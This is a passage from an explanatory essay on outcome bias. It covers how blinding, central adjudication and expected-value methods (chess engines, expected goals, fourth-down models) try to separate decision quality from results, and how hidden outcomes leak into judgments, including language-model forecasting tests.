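Blinded and unblinded trials may differ in other ways that hide the bias. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that loosely run trials, which accept a wide range of patients and do little to make them stick to the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Suppose a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.70 in a tightly run, blinded trial and a true odds ratio of 0.88 under looser conditions. If unblinded assessors in the looser trial exaggerate the benefit by 20%, they will report 0.88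 × 0.80, or about 0.70, and comparing the two trials will show no bias. The more common worry is that trials with blinded assessors tend to be better designed in other respects, which should make the unblinded trials look even more exaggerated.

Some trials may also have been wrongly labelled as blinded or unblinded. Training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, quote a finding that 26% of articles gave no information about blinding beyond the phrase "double blind". The MetaBLIND team often had to infer who was blinded, and assessors who start out blinded can discover the treatment later. Researchers can test whether blinding held, but those tests have problems too. If a fifth of the trials in each group were mislabelled, a true ratio of 0.71 would look like 0.81, which would explain only part of the gap.

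The two methods were also applied to different kinds of trial. About 70% of the trials in Hróbjartsson's binary review tested surgery or another procedure. In MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors, about half of the trials tested drugs and only four of the 397 tested an operation. Since the updated review found more bias in trials of non-drug treatments, MetaBLIND may have sampled the areas where blinding matters least.

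MetaBLIND's outcomes were also less open to interpretation. It counted heart rate and a saliva test for nicotine exposure as subjective outcomes, with a low degree of subjectivity. Eight of its 46 meta-analyses had highly subjective outcomes, compared with 30 of the 43 trials in the updated review. This explanation is weakened by the ratio for those eight meta-analyses, which was 1.10, in the opposite direction from the expected bias. The range of 0.75 to 1.63 is too wide to rule out a substantial bias, but MetaBLIND provides no evidence of one in its more subjective outcomes.

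Within-trial comparisons also have a selection problem, because few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and researchers may be more likely to use both when they already suspect bias. These comparisons are still the better evidence on whether knowing the treatment sways an assessor, since both assessors judge the same patients. But MetaBLIND gives reason to doubt that trials in general are as distorted, on average, as the trials in those reviews.

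### Checking the verdicts centrally

Large trials often send possible heart attacks, strokes and other events to a central committee of experts, who judge them again without knowing which treatment each patient received. If doctors at the trial's hospitals were biased in favor of the treatment, this central adjudication should make it look less effective.

Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients and found no difference between the two methods on average, with a ratio of 1.00 (range 0.97 to 1.04).

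This is weaker evidence against observer bias than it appears. The doctors in 35 of the 47 trials were already blinded, so comparing their assessments with a blinded committee's can't show what blinding does. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* illustrates this with a trial outside that review. It covers 4,881 patients who received aspirin with either clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, or a placebo. The committee's verdicts barely changed the estimated benefit, and the article limits its conclusion to studies in which the blinding is well controlled.

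In another ten trials in the Cochrane review, the doctors knew the treatment, and the committee judged only the events those doctors reported. Such a committee can reject a false report but can't find a stroke that a hopeful doctor failed to mention, and Hróbjartsson's team found leniency of that kind. The ratio for these trials was 1.11, with a range that included no difference. The committee identified events independently of unblinded doctors in only two trials. Their ratio was 0.76, similar to the within-trial reviews, but the range ran from 0.48 to 1.12, and two trials are far too few to support a conclusion.

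*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviewed 12 studies of adjudication and found no stroke trial whose result would have changed without it, even among trials with poor blinding. It also reports simulations in which misjudging between about 2% and 6% of patients was enough to change a trial's result if doctors' errors favoured one treatment. If blinded doctors made random errors, they would have had to misjudge about 65% of the events in a simulated trial of 5,000 patients to change its result.

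Disagreement between doctors and a committee is therefore a poor guide to bias. In the stroke trial described in *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, local and central assessors gave different disability scores to 25.8% of patients, but both sets of scores showed no clear effect from any of the three drugs tested.

Committees can also introduce errors, such as rejecting a real event because the hospital didn't send enough documents. According to *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, the result of the PARAGON-HF trial was borderline based on the committee's verdicts but positive based on the doctors' reports. It was also positive when experts judged the events again by less strict criteria.

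Adjudication is also expensive. In nine stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues put the average cost at about £2,300 for each outcome the committee corrected. They think adjudication may be unnecessary when the original assessors are blinded but more important when they aren't. That seems right, provided the committee looks for events the doctors didn't report.

### Which outcomes are most exposed?

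Knowing which treatment a patient received can hardly bias an assessor's judgment of whether the patient is alive. It can more easily bias judgments of whether a wound has healed, how disabled a patient is or whether a drug caused a side effect. In one stroke trial, doctors and a committee agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event.

There is little direct evidence that the bias is larger for more subjective outcomes. In the binary trials, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The updated review found no clear relationship between subjectivity and bias either. Neither result is strong evidence against the idea, because trials rarely use both blinded and unblinded assessors for outcomes that require no judgment. The binary review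 included no clearly objective outcomes, so it couldn't test whether the bias disappears for them.

Some outcomes that look objective depend on someone's judgment. The number of days a patient spends in hospital is easy to count, but a doctor decides when the patient goes home, and may decide sooner if they believe in the new treatment. Barcot, Dosenovic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* to explain why reviewers misjudge the risk of bias from unblinded assessors. They checked 8,656 of these judgments in Cochrane reviews and found that 22% didn't follow Cochrane's handbook. Reviewers were correct less often on outcomes they had labelled objective (72%) than on those they had labelled subjective (93%).

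Patients who report their own pain or mood are in effect the assessors, so blinding the assessor means hiding the treatment from the patient. For these outcomes, Wang and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.36 when patients knew their treatment, much further from 1 than the 0.69 for outside assessors. Some of that may not be observer bias, because a patient who expects to improve may really feel better or take better care of himself. MetaBLIND again found a much smaller difference, with a ratio of 0.91 and a range wide enough to include both a large bias and none.

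Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against correcting an unblinded trial by dividing its odds ratio by 0.64 or 0.71. The ratios in their 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Much of that spread is probably noise from small trials, but assessors also differ in how much they hope a treatment works, and an average that includes neutral assessors will understate the bias of a surgeon judging an operation they invented.

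## Can a calculated expected value replace the human judge?

Blinding a trial assessor removes one source of bias, but a person still makes the judgment. Chess and sports analysts can often use the situation a player faced to calculate how good a choice was. The calculation gives the same answer whether the player went on to win or lose.

### How an engine scores a chess move

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead. From the current position it lists the legal moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it reaches. Scores are traditionally measured in pawns, so +1 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. The engine then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move, until every move available now has a score.

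A move's loss is the gap between its score and the score of the engine's preferred move. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black captures with the queen and leaves White ahead by 1.14 pawns. The engine's preferred move would have left White ahead by 0.95, so the capture lost 0.19 pawns.

The same loss matters more in a close game than in one that is already won. The chess site Lichess therefore converts scores, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), into a chance of winning:

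win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

Losing 300 centipawns from a level position lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 25%, but losing 300 from a 900-centipawn lead lowers it only from 96% to 90%. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests AI commentary on chess games, labels a drop of 20 to 30 percentage points a mistake and a drop of up to 10 a good move, so it would count only the first loss as a mistake.

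These percentages depend on the players as well as the position. Lichess puts a level position at 50%, but according to the documentation of Stockfish, a leading engine, such a position is almost certain to end in a draw. That is true of games between strong engines, but a draw is much less certain when club players reach the same position.

An engine also calculates further ahead than the player could. Judging a move against the engine's choice is therefore a little like judging it in hindsight, except that the extra knowledge comes from more calculation and not from the result. A move can be worse than the engine's choice and still be the best that a careful person could find in three minutes.

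### Ranking the world champions

*Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used this kind of score to compare 14 world chess champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. The study ran the engine Crafty on more than 37,000 positions from title matches and averaged each champion's loss per move, ignoring who won. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, came first.

Capablanca may have had easier positions to solve. He preferred simple ones, where mistakes are less likely, while Mikhail Tal sought complicated ones. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first. But steering the game towards positions you play well is also a skill, and this correction doesn't measure it.

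The choice of engine was more disputed. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions and that the study measured who played most like Crafty. Crafty's evaluation counted one of Garry Kasparov's bishop moves as an error of more than two pawns, though Riis considered the move crushing. Riis also pointed out that in a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play. The best choice then depends on which move the actual opponent is likely to answer badly.

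In a reply printed with Riis's review, Guid and Bratko argued that a weak engine can still rank players correctly. Suppose three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, and the engine finds it in 70%. If there are ten inferior moves in each position and everyone's mistakes are independent, the engine will agree with the first player this often:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 10 = 63.3%

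The other two get 56.6% and 49.9%. All three figures are too low, but the order is right.

This result depends on independence, though, which Riis disputed. If half of the weakest player's mistakes are also the engine's, the two agree on the best move in 55% of positions and on the same wrong move in another 15%. The weakest player then matches the engine in 70% of positions and finishes first.

Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis with stronger engines in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Capablanca still came out best and Steinitz worst, so a resemblance to Crafty's play can't explain those two results. Closer rankings were less stable. Kasparov overtook Anatoly Karpov, and Bobby Fischer did much better than before.

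Scores for single positions were even less stable. Ten engine versions, all searching to the same depth, scored one position from a 1914 game anywhere from −0.35 to +0.20. That spread of 0.55 pawns is about fifty times the difference between Kramnik's and Veselin Topalov's average losses in their 2006 title match (0.122 and 0.133). Such errors can largely cancel out over thousands of moves, but they make fine distinctions about a single move unreliable.

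### Rating players from their moves

A professional chess player may play only 50 games in a year, a small sample of results. Regan (2012), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that those games contain about 1,500 important moves. Regan uses these moves to estimate a player's rating on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength.

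Regan's model takes the engine's scores for all the reasonable moves in a position and predicts how likely a player is to choose each one. It has two adjustable numbers. One reflects how well the player notices small differences between moves, and the other how reliably the player avoids bad ones. After fitting both to a player's games, Regan calculates the average error that such a player would make on a fixed set of positions. Everyone in effect sits the same exam, which deals with part of the difficulty problem. The error then gives the rating:

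rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

An average error of 0.057 pawns, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is far ahead, gives a rating of about 2690. An error of 0.088 gives about 2210.

In 21 elite chess tournaments, the players' official ratings averaged 2760, and Regan's formula gave 2742 from their moves alone. The figures are close partly because Regan calibrated the formula on players with known Elo ratings, which come from results. A single match also contains too few moves for a precise rating. When Paul Morphy beat Adolf Anderssen in 1858, the formula rated their play at 2124 and 2122, each with an uncertainty range about 600 points wide.

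The international chess federation, FIDE, uses Regan's system to look for cheats, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026). The test compares how often a player chose the engine's top-ranked move with how often someone of that strength normally would. If someone of that strength has a 50% chance of matching the engine in each of 100 positions, the expected number of matches is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A player with 70 matches is four standard deviations above expectation, which is about the system's threshold for flagging a player, even one who lost every game. An honest player would score that high about once in 30,000 tries, so a federation that screens enough players will eventually flag an innocent one.

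### Expected goals

Football teams score so rarely that one lucky bounce can decide a match. Analysts therefore use expected goals, which estimates each shot's probability of going in from the results of similar past shots. A shot with a 10% chance counts as 0.1 goals whether or not it goes in. The usual inputs include the distance and angle to the goal and whether the player used their foot or head. Anzer and Bauer (2021), in *A Goal Scoring Probability Model for Shots*, fitted a model to 105,627 shots in the German Bundesliga and also included the positions of the players.

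The expected goals from each team's shots can be added up and converted into expected points. *For What It's Worth* (van Ours, 2025) does this by assuming that the number of goals follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. If one team has 2.0 expected goals and the other 1.0, the first wins about 61% of the time, draws 21% and loses 18%. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the first team's performance is worth about 2.0 points. A manager whose team plays this well three times in a row still has about a 6% chance of winning none of the matches.

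Expected goals estimate how likely a shot is to score, which only partly measures the decision to shoot. A striker who shoots from 30 metres with a teammate unmarked near the goal may get an expected-goals value of 0.03, but that figure doesn't show what a pass would have been worth. For the manager who picked the team, the chances it created are themselves a result, though one less affected by luck than the final score.

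### Going for it on fourth down

Win-probability models in American football come closer to evaluating a decision, because they compare the options a coach had. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can "go for it" (try to gain the remaining distance), try a field goal worth three points, or punt (kick the ball far downfield to the opponents). If it goes for it and fails, the opponents take over on the spot.

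Suppose a coach is too far away for a field goal. Going for it succeeds 55% of the time. Success leads to a 0.60 chance of winning the game and failure to a 0.40 chance, while punting leads to 0.48. The value of going for it is

0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51

This beats the punt by 0.03. A failed attempt lowers the team's chance of winning to 0.40, but it doesn't make the choice wrong, just as the patient's death didn't make the 90% treatment wrong.

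However, the inputs could be wrong. The two options would be equal if the true chance of success were 40%, or if the chance of winning after a failure were 33% instead of 40%.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, measured how large such errors are likely to be. They fitted a model to 229,635 first-down plays from the National Football League (NFL). The plays came from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same final result, so they provide less information than the same number of independent plays would. They then created 101 alternative data sets by drawing games, and sequences of plays within them, at random with repeats. They refitted the model to each data set and counted how many versions recommended the same choice. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83% of the versions agreed and uncertain if fewer than 67% did.

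Of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% had a confident recommendation and 27% had an uncertain one. The recommendation was nearly always confident when the best option led by more than four percentage points, and usually uncertain when it led by less than one. Confidence varied for leads between one and four percentage points, so a lead of three percentage points isn't enough to tell whether the coach's choice was clearly right.

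Two decisions from 2022 show that a larger estimated gain can be less certain. The Las Vegas Raiders would have gained an estimated 2.9 points by going for it against the Los Angeles Rams. The 90% range ran from 0 to 5, so Brill and colleagues recommended going for it. (The Raiders punted, and the Rams went 98 yards to win.) The Chicago Bears had a larger estimated gain, 4.2 points, from kicking a field goal against the New York Jets. But going for it came out ahead in 40% of the refitted models, and the range ran from −2 to 5.

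Brill and colleagues conclude that analysts shouldn't penalize a coach for ignoring an uncertain recommendation. That seems right as a rule for criticism. But the coach still has to choose, and a slightly higher estimate for one option is a reason to choose it, even when the evidence is too weak to justify blaming a coach who doesn't.

The method also understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for limited data but not for a badly specified model. Someone judging the decision from public data also knows less than the coach did. The data give the distance to gain in whole yards, so a few inches and a full yard can look the same. They also don't include the play the coach had in mind, which affects the chance of success. For example, the Philadelphia Eagles' short-yardage push, the "tush push", works much more often than the league's average short-yardage attempt.

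Some criticism of coaches still holds. Among the confident cases, coaches made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% when they should have gone for it. Private information could explain some of that caution. But teams have been going for it more often, and their success rate hasn't fallen. It probably would have if coaches had previously been turning down only the bad opportunities.

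### Do expected values predict better than results?

If expected goals measure how well a team plays, they should predict its future performance better than its past goals do. Mead, O'Hare and McMenemy tested this in the five biggest European leagues in *Expected goals in football* (2023). They found that expected goals predicted a team's later scoring better than traditional statistics such as earlier shots and goals. Brechot and Flepp had reached a similar conclusion in 2020.

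Betting odds seem to account for a team's recent performance already. In *Good Vibrations*, van Ours (2025) tried to predict match results from the odds and the home team's points and expected points from its previous three matches. Neither points nor expected points reliably improved the predictions once the odds were included. Expected goals may still be informative, since bookmakers can use them to set the odds.

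The evidence on prediction is weaker in chess. Regan compared players' moves with their ratings at the time, which doesn't test whether the moves predict later results better than past results do.

### Coaches and clubs still reward luck

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared players whose shots hit the goalpost and went in with players whose shots, taken from similar places on the pitch, hit the post and bounced out. The players who scored got more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in average performance, according to a summary from Page's university (UTS, 2019). A shot off the post is about as close as real matches come to the roulette wheel in Baron and Hershey's experiments.

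Narrow wins and losses give a similar test, since the teams have played about equally well. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) found that coaches rated professional footballers much lower after narrow losses than after narrow wins, and that three times as many players then left or lost their places. The bias was worse when the objective measures behind a rating were less complete, which suggests better measurement could reduce it.

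*Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) found that clubs in the top five leagues were also more likely to dismiss a manager who had been unlucky, especially when the team was below its target for the season. It measured luck by injuries to opponents' key players, which a manager can't control. A manager was unlucky when opponents had unusually few of these injuries.

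In *For What It's Worth*, van Ours studied 264 mid-season replacements in the same leagues. In every league, clubs were more likely to replace a manager after taking few points from the previous three matches. Low expected points had a statistically significant effect only in Germany. Van Ours reads this as outcome bias. The case for that reading is weaker in France than in England, Italy and Spain, because the two estimated effects in France were almost the same size and the one for expected points was just less precise.

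A club may also have a good reason to look at points. Expected goals describe what an average player would do with a chance, so they miss a team's skill at finishing and goalkeeping, which actual goals reflect. Although the bounce of a ball off the post is close to pure luck, a club may therefore learn something useful about its team from the points it won over three matches.

Dutch football clubs seem to consider both performance and results when deciding whether to dismiss a manager. In *Dust in the Wind*, van Ours (2026) found that performance over the whole season, measured by expected goals, affected dismissals about as much as points did. For the latest three matches, though, only points had a clear effect.

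Judging the dismissal by what happens next would repeat the mistake, because bad runs are partly bad luck and so tend to end anyway. In the five big leagues, struggling clubs won between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match after changing managers. But in the Dutch study, results improved by a similar amount in seasons when the same club had done equally badly and kept its manager.

### What the calculation leaves out

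An expected value removes the luck of one case, but it still depends on outcome information. Fourth-down models are fitted to the results of thousands of games, and expected-goals models are fitted to records of which shots went in. They also reflect how people played in those games. If coaches begin to go for it more often, the chance of winning from a given position will change, and a model fitted to the old games will be out of date.

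These models also can't easily be used to estimate what a different person would have done. *What If They Took the Shot?* (2025) adds information about the shooter to an expected-goals model. The model predicts goals better than the overall scoring rate does. But only one player takes any given shot, and the article cautions that better prediction doesn't establish whether the model can distinguish between two shooters given an identical chance.

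Someone also has to decide what the formula should count. Early fourth-down studies recommended the choice with the most expected points, but a team wants to win, and a coach one point ahead with seconds left doesn't need another touchdown. Brill and colleagues therefore reject expected points as the goal. Deciding what to count is much harder in a hospital, where a longer life may come with more pain.

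The calculation works best where nearly the same situation comes up often and someone records what happened. A hospital could use past records to estimate how often pneumonia patients like the 70-year-old woman survive on a ward and in intensive care. Because doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, the raw figures might make it look more dangerous than the ward. The hospital would have to adjust for how ill each patient was, but the record may not include everything the doctor saw at the woman's bedside that evening.

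## How do hidden outcomes leak to the judge?

A person or language model judging a case may learn its result even after an editor has deleted it. The remaining material can contain clues, and so can the choice of which cases to review. The judge may also have heard about the case elsewhere. Similarly, side effects in a blinded trial can reveal which treatment a patient received.

### Clues in the material

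The hospital's editor ends the record of the woman with pneumonia on Wednesday because her transfer to intensive care on Thursday would reveal that she got worse. Wording added later can also reveal the outcome, and it is harder to spot. A summary dictated after her death might describe Wednesday's breathing rate as alarming, while the nurse's note from that evening gives only the number.

Web pages can leak outcomes because they can change after their publication date. To test a language model's forecasting, researchers often ask it about past events and let it search for pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They fetched about 100 pages for each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the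 questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. For another question, a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also be clues. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

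Pages like these made a model look like a much better forecaster. El Lahib's team measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, the model averaged 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained the answer or strong hints. The team chose those questions because the search had revealed the answer to each, so the drop shows how much a leak can help but doesn't measure how much a typical test exaggerates a model's accuracy.

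Even if researchers removed every page with later information, the search engine's ranking could still reveal some of it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked high. The pages may be that old, but a search engine in 2018, before the pandemic, would probably have ranked them lower.

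### Clues in the selection

The choice of questions in a forecasting test can give away the answers, just as a hospital gives away the outcome if it reviews only deaths. Paleka's team give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no without knowing that she had died. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the examiner could know the answer in 2025 only if it was no.

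The team found this flaw in published tests. One test used questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have been settled so early only if the answer was yes. Forecasters could deduce the answer in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in that test and at least 10% in another.

Questions based on news reports have a different flaw, because journalists report what happened and seldom what didn't. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. The test containing this question also included altered questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

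Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the examiner could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers.

### What the authors have already seen

A journal's reviewers may have read a preprint of the study or heard its authors give a talk. Authors could also fit a plan to results they have already seen. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* therefore grades authors' prior access to their data on six levels. The last column below, which is not from the guide, lists what each level leaves open.

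| Level | What the authors prove or declare | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The data don't exist yet | Hints from pilot data or similar studies |
| 5 | The data exist, with proof that the authors haven't had access | Knowledge of other people's findings from the same data |
| 4 | The authors declare that they haven't had access | The same, or a false declaration |
| 3 | They have access but declare that they haven't looked | A quick look that nobody can detect |
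| 2 | They have seen part of the data, but not all the key variables | Hints from the part they have seen |
| 1 | They have seen the key variables but not run the planned analysis | A pattern they noticed by eye |

Suppose the nap team wants to use data that another laboratory has already collected. If the team has seen the students' memory scores but not who napped, the study is at Level 2. Once the team has seen both, the study drops to Level 1, even if nobody has calculated the difference. If the team knows the answer, PCI Registered Reports won't consider the study. At Levels 1 and 2, PCI Registered Reports usually requires extra safeguards, such as a stricter threshold for significance or an analyst who works blind. An article that combines several data sets gets the lowest level among them.

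At Level 4 and below, the grade depends on the authors' word. The levels don't cover reviewers, so even at Level 5, a reviewer may have analysed the same data and know what the authors will find.

### What a language model has read

A language model can know a result from its training data, which may describe anything that happened before its cutoff date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether an instruction could make models set this knowledge aside. They gave nine models more than 470 questions about events from 2023 to 2025 and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models still did better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction closed 48% of the gap. Fischhoff's students had the same trouble setting aside an ending they had read.

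Inspecting the models' written reasoning would not have exposed this. The models trained to reason at length made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their answers, a slightly higher share than the other models. Yet their remaining gap in Brier score was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067.

Some of that gap may come from general knowledge of the period. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that a model knows more about the period around its cutoff than about later months, so it should forecast events from that period better even if it never read the results. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. The 52% that Li's team found may therefore include general knowledge of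 2023 and 2024 as well as remembered results, so it doesn't show how often the models knew the answers. The instruction failed either way, because it told the models to use neither.

Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and results alone can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, however many questions the test contains. They propose two ways to get the missing information. Researchers can compare the model with one that can't have seen any of the results. If both get worse by the same amount on later questions, leakage isn't the cause. Researchers can also look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, since general knowledge fades gradually while remembered results stop at once. These methods detected leaks that Zhang and Stadie planted in test models, but found no significant leakage in five leading models that had done better on earlier questions.

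Even a faint memory can distort a test. Suppose a model would give an event a 60% chance without any leak, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.4², or 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. Half the leaked information has removed three quarters of the error. If the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the share of the error that disappears is

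w × (2 − w)

A model's training data may include events after the cutoff its developer publishes. Paleka's team asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because news reports in October had already discussed a visit. Still, a model that doesn't give a result when asked once may have seen it in training. The team treat a model's release date as the only firm limit on what its training data could include.

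### Recognising a company without its name

If a model has memorized what happened to a company, hiding the company's name might keep that information from affecting its judgment. An early attempt, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), replaced names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". Later researchers found that removing names often isn't enough. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced names and numbers in transcripts of companies' calls with investors, but a small OpenAI model still identified 67% of the firms. When a language model masked the details and also paraphrased the text, the share fell to 9%.

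*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) removed names, stock tickers, people, dates and price movements from news about large American companies, then asked models to pick the company from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Picking whichever company is in the news most would do better, because the right company always has news. That strategy is right 36% of the time when the alternatives are chosen at random, but 28% with the alternatives used in the paper, which were chosen to have similar amounts of news.

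A model that recognises a company may still not remember what its shares did. When Dehkordi's team restored the names, the model that was best at recognising companies didn't predict share prices any better. The team doesn't regard this as proof that the model had no memory of those prices. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately whether a model has memorised an outcome and whether that memory affects its forecasts.

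### The masked-company pilot

*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) compared judging with and without company names in a small pilot. Manchuliantsau, an independent researcher who is developing a commercial version of the method, started with 26 companies from the 2012 to 2014 intakes of Y Combinator, an American startup programme, and used public material and archived web pages to reconstruct what someone could have known about each company at the time. Five companies had mixed outcomes, which left six successes and 15 failures.

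For the blind version, Manchuliantsau removed the companies' names, web addresses, investors' names, labels that marked a company as famous, and obvious references to its brand. A language model scored each company five times. The outcomes stayed in a separate file, and Manchuliantsau froze the scores before combining them with the outcomes. The pilot's main subject was RouteCast, a scoring program whose scores were final on 7 July 2026, before anyone had labelled the outcomes. The article gives the start of that score file's cryptographic fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered a score.

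The pilot measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The blind judge reached 0.678, and a judge that saw the companies' identities reached 0.761. RouteCast reached 0.756 and a simple formula 0.700. The six successes and 15 failures form 90 pairs, so the blind judge ranked the equivalent of 61 pairs correctly and the judge that saw identities 68.5. The difference could easily be chance, since the two judges' uncertainty ranges, 0.42 to 0.90 and 0.52 to 0.94, mostly overlap.

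Even if the difference between results on the original and masked text is real, leakage might not be the cause. Wu's team found that masking also removes legitimate information. They used transcripts from after the model's cutoff, so the results couldn't have been in its training data, yet the original text still predicted credit downgrades better than the masked text did. In the pilot, masking removed the names of a startup's investors, which a person judging the company at the time could reasonably have used.

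The blind version may also have leaked. The article's list of cases has an undefined column headed "Recog.", marked yes for four of the six successes and two of the 15 failures. If this means that a person or model recognised the company from the masked text, ranking recognised companies above the others would give an AUC of 0.77, slightly better than any of the pilot's judges. The blind judge doesn't seem to have ranked them this way, since it gave the marked companies an average score of 55 and the others 53.5. Manchuliantsau presents the result as a warning that identity may leak, and doesn't claim to have shown that it did.

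### What patients' guesses show

Patients in a trial can sometimes feel which treatment they got. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) examines this in two trials of a procedure to help women conceive. A doctor took a sample from the lining of the womb, while women in the placebo group had a sham procedure that didn't enter the womb. The real procedure hurt more (4.5 against 1.4 on a ten-point scale), and 67% of the women who had it bled the next day, compared with 16% after the sham.

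The researchers asked the women which procedure they thought they had had. Of the 139 who had the real one, 89 guessed correctly, 18 guessed wrongly and 32 said they didn't know. In the placebo group, also 139 women, the numbers were 72, 40 and 27. A common summary, Bang's blinding index, subtracts the wrong guesses from the right ones and divides by the size of the group:

(89 − 18) / 139 = 0.51

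The placebo group's index is 0.23. An index of 0 means that right and wrong guesses balance, as they would by chance, and 1 means that everyone guessed correctly.

Many of the women had worked out their treatment from the pain, but others seem to have guessed from the result. About half of the women first guessed at the end of the trial, when they knew whether they were pregnant. In that group, all nine who had conceived after the real procedure guessed that they had had the real one, as did five of the eight who had conceived after the sham. The trials found no evidence that scratching affects the chance of pregnancy, so a woman could not tell from a pregnancy which procedure she had had.

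If a treatment works, guesses based on the result will often be right. Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients and a placebo cures 20%. Patients who guess "drug" if they recover and "placebo" if they don't will be right 80% of the time, even if the blinding was perfect. Asking patients to guess early avoids this problem but misses anything they discover later.

Patients' hopes can also distort the index. *Blinding Measured*, a review of 54 acupuncture studies, found an average index of 0.34 among patients who had real acupuncture and −0.20 among those who had the sham. Both groups tended to believe that they had had the real treatment, by margins of 34 and 20 percentage points. The 14-point gap between them is a better sign of how much patients could tell than the 0.34, which on its own looks like a leak. In the scratching trials the gap was 74 points, because women who had the real procedure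 tended to believe they had had it, by 51 points, and the placebo group tended to believe they had not, by 23.

The index is also unstable in small trials. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* covers a surgical trial with 13 patients in each group. When the researchers asked patients who had answered "don't know" to guess, the index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other.

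Patients who know their treatment don't necessarily change a trial's result. Lensen's team found no sign that the groups differed in how well they timed intercourse or in how often they broke the trial's rules, though the women reported much of this themselves. CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, no longer recommends reporting tests of whether blinding worked. Most trials don't measure blinding, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*.

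### Testing a reviewer

A hospital can ask its blind reviewers to guess the outcome too. After rating the care but before learning the result, each reviewer estimates the probability that the patient survived and gives reasons for the estimate.

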